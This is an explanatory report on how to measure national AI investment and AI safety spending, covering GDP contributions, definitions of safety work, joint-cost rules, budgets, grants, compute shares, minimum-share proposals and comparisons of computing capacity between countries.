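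Axios reports their results for two quarters. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment contributed 0.75 percentage points to US economic growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 after. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed about 1.18 points before imports and 0.73 after, or roughly a third of the 2.1% growth. The contribution after imports rose about fivefold between the two quarters, mostly because investment contributed more and partly because net imports subtracted less. The series ends there, so it does not cover the third quarter of 2026, when growth reached 4.3% according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

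Soto and colleagues subtract only imports of computers and their parts, but their totals for data centres and power facilities can also include imported electrical and cooling equipment, which would make the net contribution too high. They leave out all communications equipment, because the category includes mobile phones and broadcasting equipment. Data centres need a lot of communications equipment, so this omission could make the contribution too low.

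### Why data-centre spending is only partly AI

Every category in these estimates includes things other than AI. Computer investment includes ordinary office machines, software includes payroll systems, and power facilities also serve factories. Data centres host websites and databases as well as AI models. Carpinelli and colleagues think these conventional services probably still bring in most of the large cloud providers' revenue.

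Companies' own investment figures are also hard to use. Soto and colleagues point out that Amazon, the largest spender, also builds warehouses, and that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. That share covers everything Amazon has accumulated, and AI makes up a much larger share of its new spending. Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 fiscal year, with "more than half" in the United States, so almost half could count as investment in other countries' accounts. Company figures can also be too low, because technology firms increasingly lease data centres that others have built.

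One way to isolate AI spending is to compare total spending with its earlier trend. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, estimate that American GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percentage points larger than it would have been if spending on data centres, power, equipment, software and R&D had followed its 2011–2022 trend. This method avoids counting ordinary office computers as AI if companies would have kept buying them at the old rate, but it also leaves out any AI spending that was already part of the trend. Soto and colleagues warn that such comparisons become less reliable with time, as other changes move spending away from the trend.

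Another approach is to measure what technology industries produce instead of what companies buy. Using this method, Carpinelli and colleagues find that these industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in that half-year. This measure includes sales of cloud and AI services, which investment figures miss, but also everything else those industries produce.

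| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Before imports (points) | After imports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q1 2025 | Technology investment | over 1 | 0.3 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q1 2025 | Output of technology industries | not applicable | 0.5 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q2 2025 | Technology investment | not given | 0.6 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q2 2025 | Output of technology industries | not applicable | 0.7 |
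| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | Software, data centres, power and computers | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | Software, data centres, power and computers | 1.18 | 0.73 |

Panday and Gruenwald's figure of 0.5 doesn't belong in this table because it compares the size of GDP with a hypothetical path since 2022, while the other figures are contributions to growth in a single quarter.

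Sales of AI services could soon matter as much to GDP as the construction of data centres. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year. It would pay for itself in five to nine months. This assumes that customers rent it all the time at the listed price, but large customers often negotiate their own terms.

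### A satellite account for AI

BEA could avoid some of these problems with a satellite account, a set of statistics that regroups the national accounts around a theme such as tourism or the digital economy. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes a way to build one. Statisticians would choose the relevant products from BEA's detailed tables, estimate how much of each is AI, and then calculate what each industry contributes to GDP.

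Estimating the AI part is again the hardest step. BEA's tables have no category solely for AI, although they are detailed enough to have three for powered woodworking saw blades. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips, so BEA might have to buy data from a private firm or use the published accounts of companies such as Nvidia. For software, it could use the number and pay of data scientists and similar workers, though many of them also do other work. The account would therefore also depend on estimates of AI's share of each product, but statisticians could choose a separate source for each one instead of relying so heavily on patents.

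BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced in June that the agency would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. They are meant to cover production, including data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. Production differs from investment. An American company that sells AI services to customers in Japan adds to American AI production. An American hospital that buys an imported AI scanner adds to investment but hardly at all to production. A production account could therefore show a very small AI economy in a country that imports most of its AI, even if its hospitals, ministries and armed forces were spending heavily on it.

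## Counting spending on AI safety

AI safety spending is money meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm. It is harder to count than AI spending, because safety work is usually a small part of AI work that is itself part of something larger. The hypothetical drone programme costs 1,000 million, of which 170 million is identifiable AI. Within that, 30 million pays for testing, and only some of the testing is about preventing harm. To get from the programme to a safety figure, an analyst has to estimate two shares:

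**AI safety spending = programme cost × AI share × safety share of the AI work**

Errors in the two shares multiply. An official who applied the EU's 40% tag at both steps would report 160 million in safety spending, more than five times the drone's entire testing budget.

Patent-based estimates and the new national accounts don't separate safety from the rest of AI. Analysts therefore have to work from budgets, grants, staff lists and records of computing power, each of which covers a different kind of safety work.

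### Three definitions of safety

| Definition | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Narrow | Research on alignment, interpretability and control |
| Middle | The same, plus evaluations for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, and model security |
| Broad | The same, plus regulation, assurance and ordinary reliability testing |

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Control researchers assume a model may be untrustworthy and try to limit the damage it could do, for example by having a second model check its actions. Assurance, in the broad definition, means independent checks that a system meets a standard.

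The narrow definition suits someone who wants to know whether the science of safety is keeping up with AI, while the broad one suits a finance minister who wants to know what the country pays to keep AI from hurting people. Either figure can be right, but comparing a narrow figure for one country with a broad figure for another is almost useless.

Journalists also use the phrase for money outside all three definitions. The "safety spending" described in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) is election money. A keyword search of news reports could easily add this money to a total for research spending.

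### Three hard cases

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, but it also turned language models into products that people would buy. Under the narrow definition, only research into better versions of the method should count. The middle definition adds the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Under the broad definition, an analyst could also include training that makes answers more accurate, although accuracy is most of what customers want from the model.

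Tests of a weapon's autonomy are harder to classify, because a weapon is supposed to cause harm. Suppose the drone's 30 million for testing consists of 10 million for certification, 8 million to check that the drone stops when its operator orders it to and that an enemy can't take it over, and 12 million to check that it lands reliably. The narrow definition gives zero, the middle one 8 million and the broad one 30 million. If some of the 12 million instead went on checking that the drone hits its targets, I would not count that part as safety, although it could be argued that an accurate weapon kills fewer bystanders.

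Cybersecurity for model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, belongs in the middle definition. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards and use it to attack others. But the developer also wants to keep its weights from competitors, and would pay for much of this security even if its models were harmless. Counting only the extra spending on security because the model is dangerous would be fairer, though few developers could say how much that is.

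### Joint costs

Human-feedback training and weight security are examples of joint costs, where one activity serves two purposes. Sheep farmers have the same problem when they work out the cost of wool, since the same grass also produces the mutton. Joint costs have no true split for an accounting rule to find.

Take an invented developer that spends 200 million on a new model:

| Activity | Cost (millions) | Makes the model safer | Makes the model more useful |
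|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and control research | 6 | yes | no |
| Evaluations for dangerous abilities | 8 | yes | no |
| Filters against misuse | 6 | yes | no |
| Human-feedback training | 50 | yes | yes |
| Reliability testing | 30 | yes | yes |
| Research on new abilities | 100 | no | yes |

Purely safety work costs 20 million and joint work costs 80 million. Suppose also that the developer could save 15 million of the joint costs by dropping the ratings and tests that it pays for only because of safety. The safety share then depends on the rule:

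| Rule for joint costs | Calculation | Safety spending (millions) | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count none | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| Count the extra cost due to safety | 20 + 15 | 35 | 17.5% |
| Count half | 20 + 40 | 60 | 30% |
| Count all | 20 + 80 | 100 | 50% |

The share varies fivefold although the developer has not changed anything it does. The narrow definition would lower it further, to 3%.

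Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use the strictest rule, classifying any work that improves a model's abilities as capabilities work, even if it also makes the model safer. They propose that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power, so that outsiders can verify a slowdown in AI development. The strict rule makes sense for this purpose because a company could otherwise keep improving its models under a safety label. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases.

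Their rule gives only a minimum for safety spending, though, and it could exclude the most useful safety research because companies want to use it. For example, if researchers discovered that an interpretability method also made models cheaper to train, further work on that method would stop counting as safety work.

### Budgets of public bodies

The simplest way to count public spending on AI safety is to add up the budgets of bodies set up to work on it. In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. For fiscal 2024, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for an institute of the same name within the national standards agency. Both sums were start-up funding, so they are poor guides to what the two bodies spend now.

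Even Britain's initial £100 million was not purely for safety, because the announcement was also about helping the country build and adopt AI. The American institute's $10 million would not include the standards agency's staff and buildings, which the institute could use. Companies also let such institutes test models before release, and no public budget records the value of that access.

In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An analyst who searches budget documents for "AI safety institute" could conclude that both countries had stopped funding AI safety.

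The EU's AI Office would need to be treated differently because it both enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models and promotes the use of AI in Europe. Its enforcement work counts under the broad definition, its model evaluations under the middle one, and its promotion of AI under none of them. Adding its whole budget to those of the British and American institutes would mix these three kinds of spending.

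Much public money for AI safety probably goes through general research funding rather than such bodies. GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026) quotes the White House budget office's AI research priority for fiscal 2027, which covers new AI architectures, high-performance techniques, robustness and security against attacks, and the "interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems". Interpretability and controllability clearly fit the narrow definition of safety, but they share the priority with work on making AI more powerful. An agency can follow the priority without spending anything on either, and its AI total would look the same as if it had.

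Ordinary departments also combine safety with other AI spending in their budget requests, though the sums are smaller. GovWin lists an $8.0 million request from the Labor Department to expand its use of AI. The money would pay for meeting risk standards for high-impact uses, as well as computing infrastructure, software licences and AI literacy programmes. The Department of Veterans Affairs is requesting $4.7 million to pilot and expand AI tools while maintaining rules for their safe and ethical use. Both requests include some safety spending under the broad definition, which could be a few hundred thousand dollars or several million.

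### Research grants

Analysts can search for safety research in the same grant databases they use to find AI, but safety grants are rarer, so wrong matches distort the total more. The agency in the earlier example has 10,000 grants of 1 million each, 500 of them for AI. If 10 of those 500 are for safety, a search that flags 80% of the safety grants and wrongly flags 2% of the other AI grants will find 8 safety grants and about 10 others. The analyst would then report about 18 million instead of 10 million. If the analyst skipped the AI step and ran the same search on all 10,000 grants, with the same error rates, the total would be about 208 million.

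Identifying AI safety grants by keyword with a low error rate is difficult because other fields use the same words. Geneticists align DNA sequences, engineers work on control systems, and "safety" appears in grants about drugs, roads and food. Requiring the word "AI" as well removes many of these, but it keeps projects that use AI to make something else safer. For example, a system that predicts which hospital patients will fall does nothing to make AI itself less dangerous. A language model could probably distinguish such projects from AI safety research if given a good abstract. Analysts would still need a rule for joint costs, such as a project on more reliable image recognition, where the same spending serves both safety and general performance.

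### Philanthropic grants

Philanthropic money is easier to trace than public money because foundations often publish each grant with its stated purpose. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million over five months. Like an appropriation, that figure is planned spending. The grants may run for several years, so an analyst must choose between counting each one in full when the foundation awards it and spreading it over the years of work.

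Double counting is a risk here too, because foundations often give through specialist funds, which then list the same money as their own grants. Philanthropic and public totals can also overlap. For example, Open Philanthropy contributed to a National Science Foundation programme on safe machine learning, so an award from that programme could be counted in both.

Many grants pay for scholarships, conferences or policy work instead of research. These grants help the field grow, but none of the three definitions clearly includes, for example, a summer course for students. Leaving such grants out would make a philanthropic total much smaller and more comparable with a count of public research.

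### Staff numbers times cost

Where budgets are missing, analysts can estimate spending by multiplying the number of people who work on safety by the average cost of employing one. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, with a range of 200 to 1,000. A spending estimate based on that range would vary fivefold even if the cost per person were known exactly.

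Pay varies even more. At an assumed university cost of $150,000 per person per year, 400 people cost $60 million a year. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the cost of Anthropic's employees at more than $100,000 per person per month. At that rate, the same 400 people would cost over $480 million a year. The Anthropic figure probably includes shares as well as salaries, and it is an average for the whole company. Applying either per-person figure to both universities and leading developers would make the estimate badly wrong.

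Job titles are also an unreliable guide to who works on safety. Someone on a safety team may spend half the week on product features, while an engineer on another team builds a misuse filter. Staff counts leave out computing power, which can cost an AI developer more than its researchers do. As AI systems take over more research, a safety team could shrink while doing more work, and an analyst who relies on headcount would report a cut.

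### Share of publications

Counting papers avoids the problem of pay. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. This share does not measure spending, because a theoretical paper by two doctoral students counts as much as a study that needed thousands of processors.

Secrecy can also change the safety share of publications. A developer has commercial reasons to keep a better training method secret, but often gains goodwill by publishing safety research. If companies publish less about capabilities and the same amount about safety, that share will rise without any change in spending.

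### Share of computing power

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, or compute. Safety work took about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI took about 12%.

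One week is a short period for this kind of work. If safety takes 6 units out of 100 and the company then starts a training run that needs another 50, the safety share falls to 4%, even though safety still gets 6 units. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

The 6% is a share of research compute, so it leaves out the compute that serves customers. Dean and Larsen give an invented disclosure that shows how much this matters:

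| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the "other" research is about safety, this company could accurately report a safety share of 4% of its total compute or 6% of its research compute. Under the middle definition, which also counts the misuse filters, it could accurately report 8% of its total compute.

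Companies and regulators have a good reason to measure compute instead of money. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But it is much easier to verify that a processor ran for 1,000 hours than to verify what it was used for. Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish descriptions of, for example, 30 projects classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, and that an outside auditor verify the whole disclosure. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to mislead the auditors. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire share for other research in their example, which is 4%.

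### What company accounts add

The documents that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its share offering made much more of its finances public. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Six percent of that is $537 million, but this is not necessarily what Anthropic spent on compute for safety.

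That calculation applies the 6% to the whole compute expense, which probably includes compute for customers, although the 6% covers only research. If research used half of the compute, the estimate would be about $268 million. The week in July also falls just after the half-year ended, and neither figure includes safety researchers' pay.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the main document for the offering, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not commit the company to spending any particular amount on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the document plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That would not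 be surprising in a document for investors, who may see safety as an expense. When the company writes for people who worry about AI, it has an incentive to emphasise that willingness.

McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and that critics say its commitment to safety will now be tested. Regular company accounts may not help much to settle the matter, because American accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development expense but not to divide it between safety and capabilities.

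Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures such as its compute shares from inside the company. They could check how staff classify safety work, but they may not be able to publish everything they learn. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR had extensive access to the company, which then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. An evaluator could likewise confirm a safety share without naming the projects behind it.

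### What companies could report

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research. Three of them would help to estimate safety spending:

- The number of researchers in each team, without product, marketing and legal staff.
- The amount of compute used for each activity, such as pre-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments and serving customers.
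- The share of all research and development spending that goes on compute.

The compute categories do not include safety. Interpretability experiments would be counted under "experimentation", and "evaluation" would cover both tests for dangerous abilities and tests of mathematical ability. Adding a safety label to each category would partly solve this, but companies would also need a common rule for joint costs. The staff count also leaves out lawyers who work on compliance, although they belong in the broad definition.

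Combining the three measures could give an estimate of safety spending in money. Suppose a developer spends 1,000 million on research and development: 700 million on compute, 250 million on staff and 50 million on other things. Safety work accounts for 6% of the compute spending and 15% of the staff costs. Leaving aside the other costs, safety spending is 42 + 37.5 = 79.5 million, or about 8% of the total. The company and its critics could each quote the share that suits them, 15% or 6%, instead of this overall figure.

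Chan and colleagues expect companies to resist publishing their use of compute, because this would reveal their resources and productivity to competitors. Many leading developers stopped disclosing how much compute they used for their models' main training in 2024. The paper suggests that governments collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but would also hide any company that spent almost nothing on safety.

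Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing how much AI speeds up safety teams with how much it speeds up other teams. Any difference affects how to interpret a ratio of safety to capability spending. If AI made capability researchers three times as productive and safety researchers only twice as productive, the same share of the budget spent on safety would produce a smaller share of the progress.

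### Does safety receive only a small percentage?

People who worry about AI often say that safety receives a tiny fraction of AI spending. In a well-known example from 2022, 80,000 Hours contrasted the about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 with the billions spent on advancing AI. The comparison supports its point that very few resources went into that problem, but it does not measure safety's share of AI spending, because the $50 million covers a narrow aim and the billions cover many kinds of commercial development. A company's work on reliability, for example, would be missing from the first figure but could be part of the second.

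The invented developer shows what such a mismatch does. Suppose that it also spends 300 million on serving customers, so its total spending is 500 million:

| Safety spending | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 6 | All spending: 500 | 1.2% |
| Narrow: 6 | Safety and capability research: 106 | 5.7% |
| Middle, without joint costs: 20 | Development budget: 200 | 10% |
| Broad, with all joint costs: 100 | Development budget: 200 | 50% |

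The 1.2% figure measures research against everything the company does. The 5.7% figure is a better comparison because both numbers behind it cover research. Neither the 10% nor the 50% figure is wrong, but readers need to know that the 50% includes a lot of work the company would do anyway.

Analysts can make the same mistake with public figures. Dividing the American institute's $10 million for fiscal 2024 by NITRD's $3.9 billion of federal AI research gives about 0.3%. But the $10 million leaves out any safety research that other agencies fund, which the $3.9 billion includes. Some model evaluations also do not count as research and development under the Frascati Manual, so an analyst could include safety spending in the numerator that is missing from the denominator.

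Anthropic's 6% has the best-matched numerator and denominator of the available figures, because both measure research compute at the same company in the same week. It suggests that the claim is right about research at leading developers, at least for compute. The share may well be lower elsewhere, because Anthropic presents itself as unusually committed to safety. The share of spending could be somewhat higher than the share of compute if safety work needs more people and fewer processors. Claims of well under 1% need more scrutiny, because they can easily come from dividing spending on narrowly defined safety research by all AI investment.

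One company's share is also weak evidence of the worldwide share. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If they used half, put half of that into research, and all matched Anthropic by putting 6% of their research compute into safety, their safety research would take 1.5% of the world's AI compute. Other users may do a lot of reliability testing, but hardly anyone counts it.

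### Proposals for a minimum safety share

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on AI companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. A third of the invented developer's budget is 67 million. The developer would meet the target if it counted all its joint costs as safety spending, for a total of 100 million, but miss it if it counted half of them, for a total of 60 million.

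A percentage also needs the date of the total it refers to. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give a new alignment team, over four years, 20% of the compute the company had secured so far. If the company's compute then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a more recent proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The proposal would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, limit which models companies can use for research, and cap the risk each month. Gan then asks where extra compute for safety should come from. In his economic model, a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe without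 taking too much service away from customers or delaying new capabilities for too long.

Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. Taking it from customers causes no such delay. Which source does less harm depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid development ends. If they would gain a lot, delay does a lot of harm and it is better to take compute only from customers, but if they would gain less, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well.

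Gan finds that customer-funded safety research should come early. Under his main assumptions, this cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Because he assumes the starting probabilities, the results are better evidence about which policy works best than about how dangerous AI is. They suggest that giving safety a fixed percentage of compute every year may be a poor design, since safety would get the least compute at the beginning, when a growing developer has the least.

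Gan also tests fixed shares that a company commits to before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Such a commitment has little downside in the model unless safety work also advances capabilities. Joint costs therefore matter for regulation as well as accounting, because a rule that forces companies to do more human-feedback training could speed up the development it was meant to make safer.

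Dean and Larsen measure capabilities work instead of safety work. In their hypothetical slowdown, the share of compute used for capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. A regulator could enforce a cap like this without deciding whether every remaining project is really about safety, which avoids part of the definition problem. However, a company could meet the cap by serving more customers, without doing any extra safety research.

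Another objection to a minimum share is that safety researchers may not be short of compute or money. If they are short of good ideas or experienced people, a company can meet its target by running expensive experiments and learn little from them. The right share also varies with the product. A model that can find security flaws in banks' software needs more safety work than one that sorts photographs of crops. Companies may also relabel existing work as safety work to reach the target.

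Competition makes voluntary minimums hard to sustain, because a company that moves compute away from capabilities can fall behind rivals that don't. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share-offering document to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. A legal minimum would remove this competitive problem within one country, but not between countries.

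Governments would find it harder to apply a minimum to their own purchases, because most of the AI they buy is part of larger programmes. If the law required a third of all AI spending to go on safety, and the ministry counted only the identifiable AI parts of the drone, it would have to spend 57 million on safety, almost twice its present testing budget. If it counted the whole programme as AI, it would have to spend 333 million, almost twice what it spends on the AI itself.

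## How the counts distort forecasts and comparisons between countries

A forecaster who extrapolates a series of AI spending figures also extrapolates any counting errors in it. Suppose a government buys 1,000 million of AI in the first year and 10% more each year after that. In the first year, contracts worth a fifth of this spending mention AI in their descriptions, and three years later contracts worth three fifths do. A keyword search therefore finds 200 million in the first year and about 800 million three years later, which is growth of 59% a year. If that rate continued for three more years, the search would find 3,200 million, but the government would be buying less than 1,800 million of AI in total. The count cannot keep growing that fast because relabelling stops adding to growth once every AI contract mentions AI.

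Contract ceilings can distort forecasts even more. In the latest Brookings data, agencies had committed only 8% of the potential value of their AI contracts, whereas a forecast that treats the ceilings as future payments assumes that agencies will place every order the contracts allow.

Patent data arrive late, so the European estimates for 2023 use AI's share of patents in 2021. If AI's true share of software spending rises by a steady 40% a year, the delayed share is always about half the true share, but its growth rate is correct. The delayed figures are least useful at the start of a boom, because they show the old growth rate for two more years after growth speeds up.

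### Testing a forecast for 2025

*2020 EU AI investments* (2021), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), estimated that the EU invested €7.9–9 billion in AI in 2019, 39% more than in 2018. With "a similar level of growth", the JRC expected investment to reach €22.4 billion by 2025, above the EU's target of €20 billion a year. That forecast should be easy to test by now.

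At 39% growth a year, investment would have reached €57–65 billion by 2025. The forecast instead fits a straight line, so investment rises by the same €2.2–2.5 billion every year and reaches €21–24 billion by 2025, when annual growth has slowed to about 12%.

The following year, Evas and colleagues estimated investment in 2020 at €12.7–16 billion. The straight line gives €10–11.5 billion for 2020, so the EU seemed to be ahead of the forecast. But they also estimated that investment had grown by only 20–28% that year because of the pandemic. The line required 28% growth, so by that measure the EU was at best keeping up with the forecast.

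The two results conflict because the newer report also raised the figures for earlier years. Its growth rates imply €9.9–13.3 billion for 2019 instead of €7.9–9 billion. Comparing the 2020 figure with the older report's 2019 figure gives growth of 61–78%, about three times the rate Evas and colleagues gave. They found that growth had slowed from 43–51% in 2019, but this comparison makes it appear to have sped up.

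Fonteneau and colleagues made the next estimate for the EU, €257 billion for 2023. It can't be used to test the JRC's forecast either, because in their series EU investment had passed €22.4 billion before the JRC made the forecast.

A rough test of the JRC's forecast is to apply growth rates from the newer series, by Fonteneau and colleagues, to the JRC's revised figure for 2019. The series gives growth from 2019 to 2023 for six of its ten items: software, hardware, telecommunications equipment, research, organisational capital and training. Together these rose by about 86%, although research rose by only 13%. Growth of 86% would bring the JRC's figure to €18–25 billion in 2023, so the forecast probably came true by the JRC's own measure, perhaps early.

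This is weak confirmation, because changes in patent shares produced some of the 86%. The six items also leave out the pay of ICT specialists, and skills made up about half of the JRC's total. For a proper test, the JRC would have to apply its old method to 2025 spending.

Projecting the breakdown of the totals forward is just as risky. The public sector's share of AI investment was 41% in the JRC's figures for 2019 and 27% in the newer figures for 2023. The two reports use such different coefficients that the change in method could explain the entire drop, so a forecaster who concluded from it that governments were leaving AI to companies could be wrong.

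### Why money is a poor measure of capability

Even a perfect count of a country's AI spending would be a poor guide to what it can do with AI, because the price of a given ability falls so quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could reach the same score for $0.0004 per question.

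Suppose a health service pays for AI to read one million scans, and the next year it has five million read to the same standard:

| | First year | Next year, if the price falls 13-fold | Next year, if the price falls 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans (millions) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Price per scan | 13 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Spending (millions) | 13 | 5 | 13 |

The health service uses five times as much AI, but its spending falls by 62% in one case and stays the same in the other. Both rates of price decline are realistic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites an earlier study that found prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

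The rate at which costs fall also depends on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A ministry that buys well-established AI can therefore expect smaller savings than it would get at the average rate.

These are prices for test scores, and Roodman and Bye warn against reading them as exact. Nils Lehr, a reader, objected in a comment on their article that investors cover AI companies' losses, so prices may have fallen further than costs. Another reader pointed out that finished work also requires retries and human checks, which get cheaper more slowly. If a radiologist has to approve every scan, for example, the AI may soon make up very little of the total cost.

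Meanwhile, companies that develop the most advanced models are spending far more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's recent findings, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A country's AI spending could therefore rise or fall sharply while its use of AI grows.

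Totals that cover many years are especially hard to interpret. If the price of running a model of a given quality falls 13-fold a year, a dollar spent on it buys about 170 times as much in 2026 as in 2024, but both dollars count equally in the total.

### Counting chips and computing capacity

Analysts can avoid the problem of prices by counting AI chips and multiplying the number of each model by its performance. This gives computing capacity, which Epoch AI estimates for the whole world. But different measures of capacity grow at very different rates.

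*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) measures the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) measures the total available, including chips sold earlier. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) compares raw computing power with the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data.

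| Measure | Growth per year | Increase after three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter, since 2024 (You) | 2.5× | 16× |
| Total raw computing power, one year (Li) | 2.6× | 18× |
| Total computing capacity, since 2022 (Emberson) | 3.3× | 36× |
| Capacity to run AI agents, one year (Li) | 4.6× | 97× |

Li's two figures describe growth in the same year. A forecaster estimating how many AI agents the world could run should use the 4.6 figure, and one interested in training new models should probably use one of the lower figures.

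The gaps between countries are so large that the choice of measure matters less. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that Epoch AI can trace chips through customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

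China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its average chip is only about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. Counting chips without adjusting for performance would therefore make China's share of computing power look nearly twice as large as it is. One of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

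Electrical power is another physical measure. A large data centre's grid connection and cooling equipment are hard to hide, so outsiders can often estimate how much power it can use. But a site with older chips can have much less computing capacity than another site with the same power supply.

Customs records also miss smuggled chips. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is large enough to affect estimates of China's capacity, though smuggling may not explain all of it.

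A more basic limitation is that a chip's location does not show who uses it or for what. An American data centre can serve customers in Japan, and if the drone's software company rents servers abroad, their capacity counts towards the other country's total. The data also don't distinguish a chip that trains a weapon's autonomy software from one that recommends videos. Computing capacity is a good measure of how much AI a country's data centres can run, but it can't replace a count of government spending.

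### Estimating China's public AI research

American and European analysts most want to compare their own countries with China, but its public data are poor. China's finance ministry reports broad categories of research spending without separating AI. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET study, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated how much of the 2018 spending went to AI by examining two programmes with detailed records and applying their AI shares to the ministry's totals.

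In a search of grants from China's natural science foundation, which funds basic research, grants that matched AI terms made up 3.1% of the money. The foundation's own figures for its main programme gave 1.2% for AI, or 3.2% with automation. The estimate of AI's share of basic research therefore used a range of 1–3%.

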